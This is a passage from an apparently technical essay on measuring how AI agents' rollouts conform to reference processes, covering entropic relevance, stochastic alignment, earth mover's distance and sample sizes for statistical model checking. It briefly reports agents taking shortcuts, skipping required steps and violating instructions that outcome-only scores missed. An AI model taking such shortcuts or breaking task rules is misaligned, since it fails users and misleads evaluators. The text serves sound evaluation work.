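| X | X | 0.47 |
| Y | Y | 1.00 |
| Y | X | 1.97 |
| X | Y | 5.08 |

Unlike a distance, the score isn't 0 for a perfect match, because it still takes some bits to describe which of several sequences occurred. It also changes when the model and the observations swap places. Y's sequence acb, which is impossible under X, takes 8 bits, but X's sequence ac, which is impossible under Y, takes only 6 because it is shorter. The score also doesn't depend on how close an impossible sequence is to a possible one, so bb would take the same 6 bits as ac.

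The measure's main advantage is speed. Polyvyanyy and colleagues processed a log of 43,809 sequences with almost a million steps in an average of 0.47 seconds on a laptop. The measure works well for choosing between several automata for the same log, but scores from different logs aren't comparable, because some logs are more varied than others.

### Matching one rollout with a likely path

An ordinary alignment pairs a rollout with the acceptable path that needs the fewest edits, even if that path hardly ever occurs. Li, Polyvyanyy and Leemans (2025), in *Stochastic Alignments*, also consider the path's probability p. They choose the path with the lowest value of

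(log₁₀(d + 1))^α · (1 − log₁₀ p)^(1 − α)

where d is the number of insertions and deletions. The evaluator sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to the edits. An exact match always gets the best possible value, 0, so the probability matters only if the rollout matches no path exactly.

In the paper's case study, an auditor examines a business trip that broke the procedure. The nearest path is three edits away but has a probability of only 0.32%. With α = 0.5, the method selects a path that is four edits away and has a probability of 7.23% (the formula gives 1.22 for this path and 1.45 for the nearest one). Both alignments show that two approvals are missing. Compared with the nearest path, the end of the trip looks like an unnecessary extra step. Compared with the likelier path, the employee seems to have claimed the expenses before the trip was over, which is a more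 plausible mistake.

A similar method could give better explanations of an agent's mistakes, but a likely path isn't necessarily a safe one. If the probabilities come from past rollouts in which agents often took a shortcut, the method will tend to match new rollouts to that shortcut. In *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs*, Bogdanov, Cohen and Gal (2022) solve a different problem with a similar name, in which the step labels are uncertain, as when software recognizes activities in a video.

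### What researchers have tried on AI agents

So far, AI researchers have mostly borrowed the simpler methods of process mining. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) treats agents' trajectories as event logs and looks for where they diverge. Elkoussy and Perez based AgentLTL on conformance checking, which compares logged sequences with a prescribed process. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) applies conformance checking to a group of agents that handle coffee orders. One agent omitted the step that calculates the total. Another estimated the preparation time in 13 cases but not in four others, although the orders were similar.

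Other researchers reduce rollouts to numbers before comparing them. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes each trace with 14 numbers, covering tool use and other features, and tests whether two versions of an agent differ. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) uses entropy to measure how varied an agent's actions and whole trajectories are. Variety alone can't show what changed, since an agent that always scans and one that never does can both have an entropy of 0.

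*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) comes closest to the method of Leemans and colleagues. It calculates earth mover's distances between groups of agent trajectories, using numerical features of the trajectories instead of edit distances, and compares each result with the distance between two samples from the same group. This comparison separated 33 of 52 pairs of groups. The trajectories in that test were reference solutions, though another experiment in the paper ran one language model in two different agent programs.

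No published work seems to have tested earth mover's distance with edit distance, entropic relevance or stochastic alignment on AI agents. The measure closest to entropic relevance is the prediction error, also in bits, of Cho and colleagues' SWE-agent automaton.

Long rollouts may be hard to compare. When Polyvyanyy and colleagues analysed a log of loan applications whose long sequences rarely repeated, most of the bits came from the background code, so the score gave little information about the automaton. In *Stochastic Conformance Checking Based on Expected Subtrace Frequency*, Goulart Rocha, Leemans and van der Aalst criticize existing measures for handling partial matches badly or taking too much computation. These problems are likely to affect coding agents, which often produce sequences of dozens of steps that occur only once.

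### Estimating the probability that a requirement holds

An evaluator may need only one probability, such as the chance that the rover logs a watering within 60 seconds. Statistical model checking estimates the probability p that a rollout satisfies a formal requirement. The evaluator runs the agent n times, checks each rollout, and uses the share that passed, p̂, as the estimate. The requirement can be a timed automaton, a limit on a signal or any other rule that a finished trace can pass or fail.

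Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error if the rollouts are independent and take place under the same conditions:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to calculate a confidence interval for the probability that a rollout meets a requirement about time or order. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) applies it to random processes such as stock prices. Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives

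n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Setting both ε and δ to 0.05 gives 737.8, so 738 rollouts are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, 185 rollouts are enough for an error of at most 0.10, and 18,445 are enough for an error of at most 0.01.

The number of rollouts needed doesn't depend on their length or the size of the alphabet. The same rollouts can be used to check several requirements. To keep all ten estimates within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the evaluator replaces 2/δ with 20/δ, which raises the number only to 1,199. The evaluator has to fix the number in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good invalidates the guarantee.

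Dantas and colleagues note that safety is probabilistic for agents whose behaviour varies. They describe a logic called PCTL for requirements such as "this rule holds with a probability of at least 0.95". With 738 rollouts, Hoeffding's bound confirms that requirement only if every rollout passes. In that case, the exact calculation for rare failures is less cautious and would put the probability at 99.6% or more.

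Fewer rollouts can be enough when results hardly vary. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulation in which a language model controlled one of the agents. It estimated the average share of "happy" agents at each step, rather than the probability of meeting a requirement. Twenty runs were enough for a confidence interval 0.1 wide (±0.05). But those runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. At that speed, 738 runs would take almost four days.

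Statistical model checking is also useful in process mining. *Statistical process discovery* (Cry, Ballarini and colleagues, 2025) uses it to approximate an automaton's stochastic language by random sampling when exact calculation would take too long.

### What a perfect match doesn't show

A perfect match between two distributions of sequences gives no information about timing, force or the user's reaction if the symbols omit them. If a good rover and the rough rover both follow the reference path in every rollout, the earth mover's distance between their distributions is 0, however many rollouts the evaluator collects.

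Leemans et al. and Polyvyanyy et al. both discard the exact times of steps. According to RWTH Aachen University, where some of this work took place, Tobias Brockhoff has extended the earth mover's method to include time, so that it can detect changes in delays as well as in the order of steps. A similar extension could include force if the robot records it.

Adding a separate comparison of forces may not be enough. Suppose two rovers each omit the scan in 10% of rollouts and use too much force in 10%. The first rover makes both mistakes in the same rollouts, so 90% of its rollouts are free of them. The second never makes both at once, so only 80% are. The rovers have the same distribution of sequences and the same distribution of forces, but the second damages or neglects twice as many plants. To detect this difference, the evaluator has to keep the sequence and force of each rollout together.

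### When a difference isn't a fault

A distance from the reference shows only that behaviour differs, which doesn't mean it is worse. Suppose the reference distribution comes from a wet month in which the wheel slipped once on 20% of trips and the rover called "move" again each time. In a dry month, the same rover never slips, so it never retries. The two distributions are 0.2 × 1/7 = 0.029 apart, although the rover made no mistakes in either month.

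The size of a distance also doesn't reliably indicate harm. If moving before unlocking is safe, a rover that swaps those two steps in half of its rollouts is harmless, but its distance from the reference path is 0.5 × 2/6 = 0.167. A rover that omits the safety scan in 1% of rollouts has a distance of 0.0017, a hundred times smaller.

*GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of work with maps and other geographic data, uses closeness to a reference trajectory as a diagnostic rather than as its main score, because a task can have many equally valid trajectories. Closeness also doesn't guarantee success. The agents carried out 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks.

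An evaluator can use a distance between the two distributions to find behaviour worth examining, then judge that behaviour by the task's rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts such rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them. In 424 traces from τ²-bench, it found violations that outcome-only scores had missed.
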